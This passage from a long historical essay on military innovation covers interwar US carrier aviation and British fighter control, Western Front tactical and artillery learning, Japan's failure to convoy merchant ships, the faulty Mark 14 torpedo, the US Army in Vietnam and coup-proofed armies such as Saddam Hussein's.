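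Cote attributes the difference to relations between the services. The Navy developed Polaris as a rival to the Air Force's weapons, at a time of intense competition, and the Air Force's own forces then became harder to destroy. By the time of Trident II, the services were cooperating. The Navy presented its missile as a complement to the land-based ones, which did not become harder to destroy. Cote concludes that civilian leaders can produce innovation by encouraging services to compete. Two cases cannot establish that, particularly since Polaris was the first of its kind and would probably have disrupted doctrine whatever the relations between the services. Cote himself finds the link weaker for Trident II.

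In peacetime, a service that doesn't change may lose money to another service. But competition for budgets rewards changes that persuade a defence secretary, which may not help win battles. In the 1950s the US Army feared losing its place to the nuclear-armed Air Force and reorganised its divisions into five "battle groups" each for an atomic battlefield. This rapid peacetime change did not make the Army better at fighting, and it abandoned the "pentomic" divisions within a few years.

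### Who counts as an innovator

In 2006 Adam Grissom reviewed this research in *The Future of Military Innovation Studies* and sorted it into four schools. They explain innovation by civil-military relations, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, and culture, meaning the beliefs that officers and politicians hold about war and their own institutions. He left out two simpler explanations, that foreign threats or new technologies cause innovation by themselves, because the field had come to regard them as background conditions at best.

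His main complaint was that all four schools start at the top, with ministers or senior officers. They explained little about changes that begin in fighting units. One of his examples is the German 88-millimetre Flak, which engineers designed from 1928 to shoot down aircraft. German crews in the Spanish Civil War used it against Soviet-built tanks. In 1937 the German army reviewed its anti-tank weapons and rejected the 88 for that role. Anyone following only the high command's decisions would have recorded that rejection, but the gun became one of the most feared anti-tank guns of the Second World War.

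Haelig calls Rosen's theory "bottom-up", while Grissom puts Rosen with the top-down schools. Both descriptions make sense, because an admiral who reforms his navy without being told to is below the politicians but far above the sailors.

After Grissom's review, scholars produced many studies of units adapting in combat. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, attributes this partly to the review but more to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which made Western armed forces unusually willing to give academics access. The new studies soon drew criticism. Sergio Catignani, who studied the British army in Afghanistan, argued that informal networks of soldiers sharing solutions do not prove that an institution has learned. Good improvisation by units may even reduce the incentive to change the rules at home. Nina Kollars reached a similar view of soldiers who turned supply trucks into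 armed "gun trucks". Their networks solved the immediate problem but did not necessarily produce any permanent change.

These studies gave the field much better evidence about adaptation, but they may also have made the contrast between peace and war look sharper than it is. Researchers studied small changes in war zones and large ones in peacetime archives, so few of them could have noticed a small peacetime change, such as a sergeant's improvement to a routine.

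### Carriers and fighter control

Two interwar successes show that a service can make a major change when no enemy is forcing it to. One is American carrier aviation, Rosen's own example. According to USNI Blog's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014), he dated the change from 1919, when the US Navy's General Board first considered naval aviation, to 1943, when the Navy published PAC-10, its doctrine for carrier warfare.

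Rear Admiral William Moffett became the first chief of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921. Aviators objected at first because he was a battleship man, but that background let him argue for carriers as mobile air bases to officers who would not have listened to a pilot. He and his allies won the struggle for power in the officer corps, and Rosen thinks the new idea of naval warfare would have been futile if they hadn't. Moffett stayed in the post for 12 years, which fits Krepinevich's finding that long tenure for leaders helps innovation. Krepinevich also stresses fleet exercises, which are an imperfect substitute for combat but better than argument alone.

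No enemy attacked the Navy's ships with carrier aircraft in the first 22 of Rosen's 24 years. Officers expected a war with Japan across the Pacific, but that threat had not yet caused them any losses. This is strong evidence that a service can build a new arm through leadership and anticipation.

The last two years weaken the example a little. In December 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft sank or damaged all eight battleships at Pearl Harbor, while the American carriers were at sea. Rosen's definition of a major innovation requires a service to downgrade its traditional missions, and it is hard to argue that the US Navy had done so before the attack forced it to. PAC-10 appeared after a year and a half of carrier fighting. The Navy could switch quickly only because it already had carriers and trained aviators, so the loss of the battleships completed a change that 20 years of peacetime work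 had made possible.

Britain's air defence went further before the war began. In 1917 the only way to protect London from bombers was to keep fighters in the air on patrol, which wasted fuel and tired out pilots who usually found no enemy. By 1940 radar stations on the coast detected approaching aircraft. Staff in operations rooms combined the radar reports with sightings from ground observers, and controllers directed fighters towards the raid by radio. This let the RAF keep its squadrons on the ground until it needed them.

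Britain built most of its new air defence system in the 1930s. The RAF began to restructure its training and war planning in 1932, and between 1933 and 1938 Britain developed the Spitfire, the Hurricane and radar. In 1936 the RAF split up its home command, which had held both bombers and fighters, and created a separate Fighter Command. The British had some experience to draw on from Germany's air raids in the First World War, but no enemy bombed Britain while they built the new system.

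Threat alone does not explain the result. Mallinson notes that politicians were happy to pay for a large bomber force as a deterrent to Germany, since it was much cheaper than an army. The German threat therefore strengthened the case for bombers before it helped the fighters. The British case also does not settle whether Posen or Rosen is right. Posen sees Dowding as a maverick whom civilians needed, but Dowding was also a senior officer working inside the RAF, as Rosen's theory requires. By Mallinson's account, he got the job of creating Fighter Command "almost by default". If the Air Ministry had picked a believer in bombers, Britain might have faced the same threat in 1940 with a much weaker defence.

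Both successes came mainly from leadership and perceived threat, helped by exercises and some memory of the last war, rather than from strong selection. The first premise still holds, because the US Navy would have suffered little before 1941 if it had kept its old methods and neglected its carriers. But a force can change even when it would suffer little for staying the same.

Armed services could not tell in peacetime which changes were right. The RAF's bomber doctrine also had a forceful leader, a plausible threat and a promotion system behind it, yet it implied that air defence was futile, and only the fighting of 1940 showed that this was wrong.

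## Fast learning in a long war: the Western Front, 1914–1918

The RAF could keep its bomber doctrine for two decades because no war tested it. On the Western Front, which ran through Belgium and northern France from late 1914, every attack tested the methods of the British, French and German armies, and for three years most attacks failed in much the same way.

In 1915, attacking infantry could often cross the ground between the lines after a bombardment and take the first trench, and sometimes the second. From then on the defender had the advantage. The attackers moved on foot over broken ground, and shellfire cut the telephone wires behind them, so a runner might need an hour to tell a general where they were. The defender's reserves came up by rail and road, and its headquarters still had working telephones. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that the leading troops soon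 went beyond the range of their own artillery, and mostly could not communicate with any guns still in range. Defenders could then concentrate their fire and drive the attackers back almost to where they had started.

At Neuve Chapelle in March 1915, the British bombarded the German line for 35 minutes and took the village the same morning. They then waited hours for orders, and German reserves arrived before they moved on. A longer bombardment seemed an obvious remedy because it would cut more barbed wire and wreck more trenches, though it also showed the defenders where to send their reserves. British guns fired for a week before the Battle of the Somme in 1916.

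### British platoons after the Somme

Nearly 20,000 British soldiers died on 1 July 1916, the first day of the Somme, according to the Hoover Institution. A platoon then had about 40 men, most of them with rifles. Battalions often kept their light machine guns and grenade throwers in separate groups, so a platoon that ran into a German machine gun had little to use against it.

In February 1917 the British General Staff issued the pamphlet SS 143, *Instructions for the Training of Platoons for Offensive Action, 1917*. The Long, Long Trail's *Infantry platoons in offensive action* explains that it drew on the fighting on the Somme. Under the new scheme each platoon had one section with a light machine gun, one with grenades fired from rifles, one with hand grenades and one of riflemen. If a German machine gun held the platoon up, the first two sections fired at it while the others worked round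 its side. The pamphlet included diagrams of correct and incorrect ways to make such attacks. A companion pamphlet from December 1916, SS 135, dealt with attacks by a whole division, where the main difficulty was fitting the infantry's movements to the artillery's timetable.

Several staffs worked on the problem that winter. In *BEF Battalion Reorganization 1916/17*, a Great War Forum thread, MikeMeech (2020) points to a Fourth Army paper on similar lines, dated 12 December 1916, when Arthur Solly-Flood was still preparing SS 143.

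The learning cycle took about seven months if measured from the first day of the Somme to the publication of SS 143, or nine if measured to the Battle of Arras in April 1917, the first large British offensive after that. It is harder to say when the new methods came into general use. According to Marble, a historian of the war's artillery, many units treated the pamphlets of 1916 as advice. Headquarters became firmer in 1917 and 1918, but the army had no Inspector-General of Training until mid-1918. The starting date is also debatable, and if the cycle began at Neuve Chapelle, it took almost two years to reach SS 143.

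### German defence in depth and assault units

The Germans won few of their defensive battles without heavy losses. On the Somme, General Fritz von Below ordered his men to hold the front line to the death and to counter-attack for any ground they lost. Cowan (2019) writes in *The Introduction of New German Defensive Tactics in 1916-1917* that this prevented a breakthrough but caused heavy casualties, and that a division needed relief after two weeks on average.

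The German high command (OHL) issued a new manual on 1 December 1916. A few men were to hold the forward trenches while the division fought the main battle around the front line instead of in it. Troops could withdraw temporarily if they retook the position before the battle ended. The manual was less new than its reputation suggests. In October 1915 OHL had already called for at least two positions, far enough apart that an enemy would need a separate operation to attack each, and soldiers on the Somme had moved out of their trenches into shell holes, which enemy gunners found harder to locate. Cowan therefore calls the manual a codification of existing practice.

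OHL then had to get the army to follow the new tactics. It set up week-long courses for divisional commanders and staff, which may have trained 500 to 600 officers by mid-April 1917. But on 28 March, less than two weeks before the British infantry attacked at Arras, the 17th Reserve Division was still issuing orders based on the old tactics. OHL had added to the confusion in January by circulating a report from Below's army that again told defenders to resist to the death, and the infantry regulations of February said much the same.

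Arras began with a serious German defeat. The 3rd Bavarian Division, which joined the battle on 11 April, did much better. Its commander, Karl von Wenninger, had been running one of the courses, yet he first ordered a traditional continuous trench. His subordinates objected that British aircraft would see it, so he let them use shell holes instead. They kept the front line thin and hid most of the machine guns in a zone 500 to 1,000 metres deep behind it. The division lost just over a third as many men as it had on the Somme.

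About 1,500 officers came to hear Wenninger explain what he had done. His army group wanted to take the idea further, but the neighbouring army group objected that the Bavarians had fought in the open because of the earlier defeat, and that copying them elsewhere would mean abandoning two crucial positions. Wenninger himself warned against generalising from one division's experience. OHL settled on a compromise in June and made it binding, then rewrote the manual in September. The idea came into something close to general use a year or more after the first weeks of the Somme.

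German assault tactics developed more slowly. In March 1915 the army formed a small detachment to test ways of attacking trenches. Captain Willy Rohr, who took it over later that year, trained small groups to advance with grenades, mortars and flamethrowers and to go around strongpoints. In an interview with Filipoff about his book *Dying to Learn*, the political scientist Michael Hunzeker says that much of the important thinking was done under Erich von Falkenhayn, who led the high command until August 1916, but that the army would not have adopted the tactics wholesale without the support of his successor, Erich Ludendorff. Large numbers of divisions first used them together in the offensive of March 1918, three years after the first trials. Strategy partly explains the delay, since Germany was mostly on the defensive in the west in 1917 and had less use for a new way of attacking.

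### Artillery fire without ranging shots

In 1915, a battery usually fired single shells at a target and corrected its aim from an observer's reports until the shells hit. Doing this with hundreds of newly arrived guns warned the enemy of an attack. Gunners could hit a target with the first shell only if they knew where the target and their own gun were, how that particular gun shot, and how the air would affect the shell's flight.

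British gunners had several ways of finding hidden German guns. Aircraft could photograph them, but not in fog, and the Germans used camouflage and decoys. In flash spotting, observers at different posts each measured the bearing of a gun's flash, and the gun lay where the bearings crossed. Acoustics Today (2020) describes three or four posts spread along 3 to 4 kilometres, with telephone lines to a central switchboard. When many guns were firing, two observers might take bearings on different flashes. Each observer therefore pressed a key when he saw a flash, and if the signals reached the switchboard together, the observers had probably seen the same gun.

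Sound ranging used a row of microphones instead. If the sound of a gun reaches microphone A one second before microphone B, the gun is about 340 metres closer to A, because sound travels about 340 metres a second. The points where the gun could be form a curve called a hyperbola. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the gun is where the two cross. Wind and temperature change the speed of sound, so the calculation has to allow for both.

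In March 1917 the British General Staff claimed that one good observation from its own sound-ranging equipment was usually accurate to within 50 yards, and the average of several to within 25. It also claimed that a single section had located German batteries 260 times in two months. Sound ranging suited a static front. When the Allies advanced in 1918, flash spotting accounted for 79% of the 425 locations in an American comparison and sound ranging for only 21%, according to Acoustics Today.

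A gun crew could make little use of an enemy battery's map reference if it had its own position wrong by 150 yards, so surveyors fixed the positions of the guns, observation posts and microphones on the same grid. The official *Report on Survey on the Western Front 1914-1918* treats the surveying of British batteries as a separate subject, alongside sound ranging and flash spotting.

Calibration corrected for differences between guns. As a barrel wears, shells leave it more slowly. Without air resistance, range would be proportional to the square of a shell's starting speed, so a 1% loss of speed would make a shell fall about 2% short, or 120 yards at a range of 6,000. Air resistance makes the real error smaller, but still large enough to miss a gun pit. The army measured the starting speed for each gun by timing its shells as they passed through screens a known distance apart. Finally, meteorologists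 sent batteries regular reports of wind, temperature and air pressure, because a headwind or cold, dense air makes a shell fall short.

These methods restored surprise only in combination. Even a perfectly calibrated gun could still miss if the map was wrong or the gunners had not corrected for wind. If any element was missing, they had to go back to ranging shots.

At Cambrai on 20 November 1917, about 1,000 British guns opened fire without a preliminary bombardment. They aimed at German batteries and left the barbed wire to the tanks, as the Western Front Association's *The Battle of Cambrai* describes. This removed a main reason for firing for days before an attack, which had been to cut the wire. The Long, Long Trail says that IV Corps worked out its part of the plan, a surprise attack with unregistered artillery, independently of the tank officers who were proposing a raid. The British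 advanced three to four miles on the first day, but they had no good way to exploit the gap, and by early December the Germans had retaken much of the ground.

| Remedy | Problem clear by | First written or tried | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| British platoon tactics | July 1916 | December 1916 to February 1917 | From April 1917, unevenly |
| German defence in depth | July 1916 | December 1916 | Second half of 1917, unevenly |
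| German assault tactics | 1915 | 1915 | March 1918 |
| British fire without ranging shots | 1915 | November 1917 on a large scale | Mid-1918 |

The new artillery methods are a difficult case for Rosen, who expected a major change to need a generation of promotions. The British needed experts in acoustics and surveying, so they put civilian scientists in uniform instead of waiting for lieutenants to become experts. Lawrence Bragg, who led the work on sound ranging, was a physicist who won a Nobel Prize in 1915, at the age of 25. But these methods made the artillery better at its existing job, so Rosen might not have counted them as a major innovation.

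Sound ranging is also an early case of wartime delegation to machines. Microphones and a recorder took over the sensing, while men still read the film, plotted the gun's position and decided whether to shell it. The army delegated the sensing because the human ear cannot measure time differences of a hundredth of a second. Human review was not slowing the guns down, so the case supports the claim that war brings delegation, but not the premise that war does this by making review too slow.

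### How lessons travelled

German units wrote after-action reports, a habit they had formed in peacetime manoeuvres. In January 1916 the German supreme command (OHL) forbade units to exchange reports that it had not approved. This rule broke down during the Battle of the Somme. According to Defence-in-Depth's *Horizontal Military Innovation and Lessons Reports* (2015), 96 divisions, about three quarters of the German army in the west, fought there, many of them two or three times. Exhausted divisions moved to quiet sectors and passed reports to their neighbours, who wanted to know what to expect before their own turn.

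In *A Case Study in Horizontal Military Innovation* (2012), the historian Robert Foley calls this horizontal innovation, as distinct from top-down or bottom-up change. On his account, the lessons moved faster because they no longer went through OHL, which endorsed the results in September 1916 and later required units to write and share reports.

Cowan agrees that reports were the main way of spreading experience on the Somme, but thinks that Foley gives them too much credit for the change in tactics. Divisions drew different conclusions, and circulating all their reports could leave a gunner and the infantry beside him working to different plans. In 1917 units complained to OHL that they were receiving too many reports, and OHL restricted direct circulation and issued its own summaries instead. Cowan's evidence is persuasive for 1917. Direct exchange quickly showed what worked, but divisions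 that moved every two weeks also needed one agreed method.

OHL could also overcome resistance by replacing commanders. Between August 1916 and April 1917, superiors moved or sacked 13 corps commanders who had held their posts since the start of the war, about a third of the corps commanders in the west. Cowan cannot tell whether this was deliberate. As with the French generals of 1914, some of the army's apparent learning may have come from replacing its commanders.

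Fox's *Learning to Fight* (2017) studied how the British army learned across several theatres of the war. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, the army's experience of small colonial wars had left it without a rigid doctrine in 1914, and this helped it adapt. Lessons spread through pamphlets, schools, after-action reports, liaison officers and civilian experts. The Strategy Bridge's *Networking to Learn* reports that Fox stresses personal networks and describes learning as "mosaic-like", with lessons moving in no single direction. An artillery officer might read a pamphlet, hear a different version at a school, and then adopt what a friend in the next division had tried the week before. This was quick and flexible, but it also helps explain why two British divisions could fight quite differently in the same month.

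Gathering more reports does not by itself help an army learn. Hunzeker and Harkness argue in *Detecting the Need for Change* that feedback works best when a group including front-line soldiers and specialists filters it before it reaches senior commanders.

### Hunzeker's explanation

In *Dying to Learn* (2021), Hunzeker asks why the German army learned faster than the British and French, although all three were working towards similar solutions. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Dying to Learn* calls the Western Front a "natural laboratory" because three comparable armies faced the same deadlock.

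He explains the difference by how each army organised assessment, command and training. He argues that an army learns fastest if it gives commanders in battle moderate freedom, controls training tightly from the centre, and has trained analysts who can reach the top commanders and tell them things they dislike. Freedom in battle produces new ideas, independent analysts pick out the good ones, and central training stops instructors who disagree from teaching the old method. If an army decentralises everything, many of its good ideas will never spread, but full centralisation lets bad ideas spread quickly.

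The German army had the most centralised training before the war and centralised it further as the war went on. The British traditionally let units train themselves and did not fully centralise training until mid-1918. According to Hunzeker, the French never really centralised training for their infantry. None of the three had planned how to learn once fighting started, and their high commands were usually too busy with daily operations to study the lessons of the fighting.

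William Philpott and Jonathan Boff's *Introduction* to a 2019 collection on the war gives almost the opposite ranking. They think the French had overtaken the Germans by late 1916 and that Germany had lost the innovation race by the last months of the war. In their view, German staff officers cared too much about uniformity and often responded to failure by tightening control instead of asking whether their ideas were wrong.

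The two accounts partly measure different things. Hunzeker looks at which army first developed a full set of modern methods and put it into practice, while Philpott and Boff look at how quickly each army answered its opponent's latest move. Central training could help an army develop and adopt new methods but hinder quick responses. Hunzeker also compares only three armies, which differed in other ways. The Germans spent most of 1915 to 1917 defending, so each Allied offensive let them test their defensive methods again. The British were meanwhile turning a small professional force into an army of millions. Evidence about the process is also uneven, because little work comparable to Fox's exists on the French and Germans, as Philpott and Boff note. Hunzeker's account of training convincingly explains why lessons spread at different speeds, but it is less convincing as a ranking of the armies.

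### The dispute over the "learning curve"

British historians began to speak of a learning curve in the early 1990s, largely to reject the older picture of brave soldiers under incompetent generals. The phrase suggests that the army improved steadily from the first day of the Somme to the victories of August to November 1918. Few specialists now defend it in that form. Philpott, in RUSI's *Beyond the 'Learning Curve'*, calls it too simple because progress went up and down and involved more than learning. At Cambrai, for instance, a sharp improvement was followed within ten days by a serious reverse.

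Historians also disagree about how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more shells and a weaker enemy. British guns fired about 1.5 million shells in the week before the Somme attack, and more than 900,000 in 24 hours in late September 1918. The German army had suffered nearly four million casualties by the end of 1916, by Cowan's figures, and its divisional staffs had become less experienced. Boff's *Winning and Losing on the Western Front*, cited by Cowan, finds that mistakes the Germans had corrected in 1917 returned in 1918.

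The effects of material and method are hard to separate because each made the other more useful. Accurate survey let a battery destroy a target with fewer shells, but a battery with only 50 shells might still fail, however good its map. Still, shells alone could not have produced the surprise at Cambrai. The British had plenty at Third Ypres earlier that autumn, and their long bombardment gave the attack away.

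The armies suffered enormous casualties as they learned. The Hoover Institution puts casualties on the Somme at about 420,000 British, 200,000 French and 440,000 German, and the front line barely moved. Not all of these losses were necessary for learning. On 1 July 1916 the French army and the British XIII Corps beside it succeeded while much of the British line failed. They had advantages in artillery, so the comparison is imperfect, but some of what the British army learned through heavy losses that day was already known a few miles to the south. Attacks still caused heavy casualties when armies used better methods, and Philpott and Boff quote the French general Charles Mangin as saying, "whatever you do, you lose a lot of men".

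### Why the front hardly moved

If attack and defence improve at the same rate, the front line will barely move despite the improvements. Philpott and Boff argue that innovation and counter-measures sustained the stalemate.

In 1917 the British and German armies each adapted to the other's methods. German defence in depth relied on counter-attacks against tired troops who had advanced too far. The British answered with "bite and hold" attacks, in which the infantry took a limited piece of ground, stopped within range of its own guns and waited. The German troops sent to counter-attack had to pass through a thick barrage, and at Third Ypres they often arrived late and with heavy losses. The Germans tried moving them closer to the front, where British shells exhausted them before they could be used. Cowan counts six heavy local defeats for Germany between June and November. But because the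 British attacks stopped after a short advance, they could not produce a breakthrough.

Neither side kept its advantages secret for long. Early in 1917 the Germans captured a French order explaining the tactics of the coming offensive, and they made defeating those tactics the main subject of the divisional courses. The British captured and translated the March edition of the German defensive manual. But German defensive methods were hard to copy, and the Allies had mixed results at best when they tried them in 1918.

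Learning also could not supply equipment that did not exist. Hunzeker describes the underlying problem as too many men and bullets in too small a space, with too few trucks and radios. Better infantry tactics got a platoon past a machine gun, but the general ten miles behind still did not know it had, and the defender could still bring up reserves by train.

In March 1918 the Germans combined a short, carefully calculated bombardment with their assault tactics and advanced about 40 miles. The infantry outran its guns and supplies, as attackers had in 1915, and Germany lost hundreds of thousands of men in the offensives that it could not replace. From August the Allies attacked one sector after another, often with little warning, and the Germans could no longer move reserves or change their methods quickly enough to stop them.

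## Armed forces that failed to learn during long wars

The British, French and German armies learned at different speeds, but by 1918 all three fought very differently than in 1914. Other forces have changed too late or hardly at all, despite having years of fighting and heavy losses to learn from. They matter to the second premise, which holds that a force in a long war either learns or is destroyed. In each case the useful questions are what signs of the problem existed, who saw them, what stopped those people from acting, and what happened in the end.

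### Japan's merchant ships

Japan imported most of its oil and much of its iron ore, so its war economy depended on merchant ships. It had ample warning that submarines could sink them. Japanese destroyers had helped escort Allied convoys in European waters during the First World War, and from 1939 the navy could follow the German submarine campaign against Britain. Yet when Japan entered the war in December 1941, the Naval General Staff had one officer responsible for protecting shipping, according to the Naval Submarine League's *World War II*. Some planners had recommended more escort vessels and aircraft in the early 1930s. Other officers expected American submarines to concentrate on warships, as Japan's own did.

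The losses soon contradicted them. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The War Against Japanese Transportation 1941-1945* (1947) found that the shipping available to Japan began to decline as early as April 1942. That month the Japanese navy assigned its first units to escort duty. It provided ten old destroyers, two torpedo boats and five converted merchant ships for the 2,500-mile route to Singapore, and a convoy of 10 to 20 merchant ships might sail with a single warship. The Allies had worked out from their own losses that a convoy needed three escorts plus one for every ten merchant ships, and twice as many without air cover. A convoy of 20 merchant ships therefore needed five escorts with air cover or ten without.

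On 15 November 1943, 23 months into the war, the navy created a central command for escorts. Regular convoys began at about the same time, but only on the Singapore route. Convoys seem not to have covered all the important routes until 1944.

| Year | Merchant tonnage sunk by submarines | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | about 725,000 | First escort units in April |
| 1943 | about 1,360,000 | Escort command and regular Singapore convoys from mid-November |
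| 1944 | about 2,700,000 | Convoys spread to other routes; most escorts have radar by December |

The 1942 figure is from HistoryNet, the 1943 figure from the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, and the 1944 figure from Osprey Publishing's *USN Submarine vs IJN Antisubmarine Escort*. Post-war counts differ, so the steep rise is more certain than the exact numbers.

Japanese naval officers planned for a decisive battle between fleets and tended to look down on escort work as defensive. The army, the navy and the civilian authorities also ran separate pools of ships, and empty ships passed each other in opposite directions during a severe shipping shortage. Convoys slowed deliveries immediately, because ships had to wait for one to form, take longer routes and keep to the speed of the slowest ship. Planners could count the cargo that went undelivered while ships waited, but they could only guess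 how many ships convoys would save.

WW2DB's *Interrogation Nav 11, Captain Atsushi Oi* (1945) records an American interview with a staff officer who had served in the escort command from its first day. Oi said that the command never had enough escorts and that most of Japan's limited radar supply had gone to combat ships. In August 1944 the main battle fleet took control of the command and could then use the escorts for other operations. Two months later, American carrier attacks on Formosa (now Taiwan) destroyed nearly all the command's patrol aircraft.

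Oi also said the navy had estimated it was sinking 16 American submarines a month. At that rate it would have sunk 192 in a year, more than the 169 the United States had in the Pacific at the end of the war. By Osprey Publishing's count, the Americans lost 15 in all of 1943. Anyone in Tokyo who believed the estimate had good reason to think Japan's methods were working.

In *Death from Below, Salvation from Above*, published by The Strategy Bridge, Phillip Ramirez attributes the contrast with Britain to civil-military relations. Both navies preferred offensive action, but British civilian leaders were better able to press their navy to adopt convoys in 1917. This fits Posen's view of how change happens, although heavy losses also helped to persuade the Admiralty. Heavy losses eventually persuaded the Japanese navy too, but by then it could not build escorts quickly enough. In June 1942, when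 more escorts might still have made a large difference, it had approved only 40 of the 360 escort frigates requested.

Better convoys might not have saved Japan's merchant ships from aircraft, which sank more than 1.2 million tons in 1944. When Japan surrendered, it had about 650,000 tons of usable steel merchant ships in its home waters, 12% of the fleet it had at the start of the war.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

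Japan's early losses would probably have been heavier, and its warning clearer, if American torpedoes had worked. The standard submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, carried about 500 pounds of TNT. According to Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss*, its secret Mark 6 exploder could detonate the charge either on contact with a hull or as the torpedo passed through the magnetic field under the keel, where a ship is most vulnerable.

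The torpedo ran 10 or 11 feet deeper than its setting, and its magnetic mechanism often set it off too early. Its contact mechanism often failed on square hits because the impact jammed the firing pin, so square hits were more likely to be duds than glancing hits.

Each fault made the others harder to find. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three faults ruins half of the torpedoes the others haven't already ruined. Of 80 well-aimed torpedoes, 40 run at a usable depth, 20 of those do not explode early, and ten of those explode against the hull. Correcting the depth doubles the successes to 20, but the other 60 still fail, and an official who trusts the torpedo will conclude that the captains can't aim. A sensible correction could even make matters worse. If a captain switched off the magnetic mechanism while his torpedoes still ran too deep, they could no longer explode as they passed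 under a ship.

Submarine captains suspected early in the war that the torpedo was faulty. The navy did not announce the depth fault until August 1942, and Defense Media Network says that Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had to force the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for torpedoes, to admit it. Nearly all the captains then asked for permission to switch off the magnetic mechanism, and their superiors refused. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-008-3*, some switched it off anyway, fired more torpedoes at each ship, and exaggerated the size of their targets in their reports to justify the extra torpedoes. They thus hid a partial remedy from the people who needed the evidence. American submarine crews claimed to have sunk almost 1.3 million tons of shipping in 1942, far more than the 725,000 tons of merchant ships in HistoryNet's count.

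After Lockwood took command of the Pacific Fleet's submarines in 1943, he combined the captains' reports with decoded Japanese messages that mentioned premature explosions, written by people who had no reason to defend American captains. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the fleet's commander, quickly agreed to disable the magnetic mechanism, and the order went out on 24 June. The failures of the contact mechanism became obvious only after that. NavWeaps dates the last correction to September 1943, 21 months after Pearl Harbor. The submarine *Barb* left on patrol on 30 September with 20 modified torpedoes, and by mid-October every submarine leaving Pearl Harbor had them, according to the Naval Submarine League.

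During the same 21 months, the US Navy wrote its carrier doctrine and replaced many overcautious submarine captains. So a force that learns quickly in most areas can still learn slowly where one office both controls a weapon and judges whether it works. The Bureau of Ordnance also had little to fear from the enemy, since a dud torpedo endangered the submarine's crew and not the torpedo's designers.

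War can also push forces towards simpler machines, as the Mark 14 torpedo shows on a small scale. Combat led the navy to switch off the torpedo's automatic magnetic sensor, which it had accepted in peacetime. A simpler mechanism took over the task, not a person, so this was not a full reversal of delegation. NavWeaps reports that distrust of magnetic exploders lasted as long as 30 years after the war.

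### The US Army in Vietnam

The Mark 14 torpedo's faults were physical, and once engineers found them, nobody could reasonably dispute the remedy. The US Army in Vietnam had years of fighting, plenty of money and an enormous amount of data, but historians still disagree about what it should have learned.

Andrew Krepinevich, then an army major, argued in *The Army and Vietnam* (1986) that the army failed because of what he called the Army Concept. Kirkus Reviews describes this as a focus on conventional war and a reliance on heavy firepower to keep American casualties low. Both had served the army well in the world wars. Against insurgents, however, firepower that saved soldiers one day could endanger them later. A company that took fire from a village and called in artillery might lose nobody that afternoon, but the villagers whose houses it destroyed were unlikely to warn the next patrol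 about a mine.

In *The Army and Vietnam*, Krepinevich says that soldiers in combat understood early that Vietnam was a different kind of war. Generals discounted their reports, according to Woodslane, the book's distributor. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of the book, the army kept to large operations and attrition until civilian defence officials openly challenged the policy after the Tet Offensive, the communist attacks across South Vietnam in early 1968. By then American combat units had been in the country for almost three years.

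Attrition meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, and the army measured it largely by counting bodies. Rosen had this kind of wrong measure in mind. Suppose American units raise the number of enemy soldiers they kill each month from 6,000 to 8,000, while the enemy recruits 10,000 a month. The body count has risen by a third, yet the enemy's army is still growing. Units also had a reason to inflate the count, because their reputations depended on it, and they could do so easily because few people could check whether a dead man had been a soldier.

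Gregory Daddis, a historian who taught at West Point, agrees that the army measured progress badly, but gives a different reason. In *No Sure Victory* (2011) he argues that the army never worked out which threat mattered most in a "mosaic" war that varied from place to place. It put more effort into collecting data than into analysing them, and mistook activity for progress. The data went beyond body counts. From 1967, for example, American advisers graded the security of thousands of hamlets every month. Reports from a province could show more patrols, more secure hamlets and more enemy attacks at the same time, and headquarters had no agreed way to decide whether that meant progress.

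Daddis's *Westmoreland's War* (2014) answers Krepinevich more directly. Daddis argues that William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968, combined attrition with securing the countryside and building up South Vietnam's forces, although many histories portray him as caring only about attrition. Daddis thinks this strategy failed largely because the United States could not give South Vietnam a government that enough of its people would support.

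Krepinevich better explains why generals dismissed the soldiers' warnings, since an army that was merely confused by its data should have welcomed them. But the warnings did not settle the matter, for a reason Daddis explains better: an officer could be right about one district and still know little about the next. After the war, Colonel Harry Summers reached almost the opposite conclusion to Krepinevich's, arguing that the army had paid too much attention to counterinsurgency. If experienced officers disagreed this much even with hindsight, the evidence in 1966 was probably less clear than Krepinevich suggests.

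It is also uncertain how much a better method would have achieved. Perlego's *Learning to Forget* places Krepinevich among the "hearts and minds" critics, who think a fuller commitment to counterinsurgency could have changed the result. If Daddis is right about the limits of American influence, the army might still have lost after learning everything Krepinevich wanted it to learn.

### Leaders who had reasons not to change

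Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in September 1980 with an army he had organised partly to prevent a coup. According to War on the Rocks, *The Dictator's Army* (2015), by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, examines how such fears affect promotion, training, command and the flow of information. A ruler who fears his officers promotes loyal men over able ones, restricts realistic exercises, makes commanders refer decisions to the capital and discourages them from talking to one another. These measures make a coup harder, but they also make the army less able to fight. A brigade commander who sees Iranian troops gathering opposite the next division may need Baghdad's permission to move, or even to warn his neighbour.

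By the summer of 1982, Iran had driven the Iraqis out of most of the land they had taken, a clear sign that Iraq's forces were doing badly. Saddam could see this, but a coup was a greater threat to his life than a lost battle. He also judged battles badly. According to IDA, an American defence research institute, he and Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, both treated their own forces' casualties as some indication of effectiveness, so a failed attack with heavy casualties could look better to them than a success with few.

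Iraq's army did improve late in the war. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, attributes this to a change in how Saddam perceived the threats against him. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula, Iraq's main outlet to the Gulf, in 1986, he began to see defeat as a greater danger than capable generals. He loosened the restrictions on part of the army, which retook Faw in about two days in April 1988. Iraq also used chemical weapons and had far more equipment, and Iran was exhausted, so the victory does not show exactly how much the reforms helped. The timing still supports Talmadge's explanation, because Saddam had kept the restrictions through more than five years of war.

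In the Southern Cameroons, a British-run territory next to Nigeria, the army wanted to change but politicians refused. Britain sent a battalion there in 1960 as an insurgency spread from the neighbouring former French territory. Harkness and Hunzeker chose this campaign for *Military Maladaptation* because existing theory predicted the army would adapt. The force was decentralised, faced a known enemy, received new commanders partway through, and had little written doctrine to constrain it. Its leaders supported change, and its reporting system worked well.

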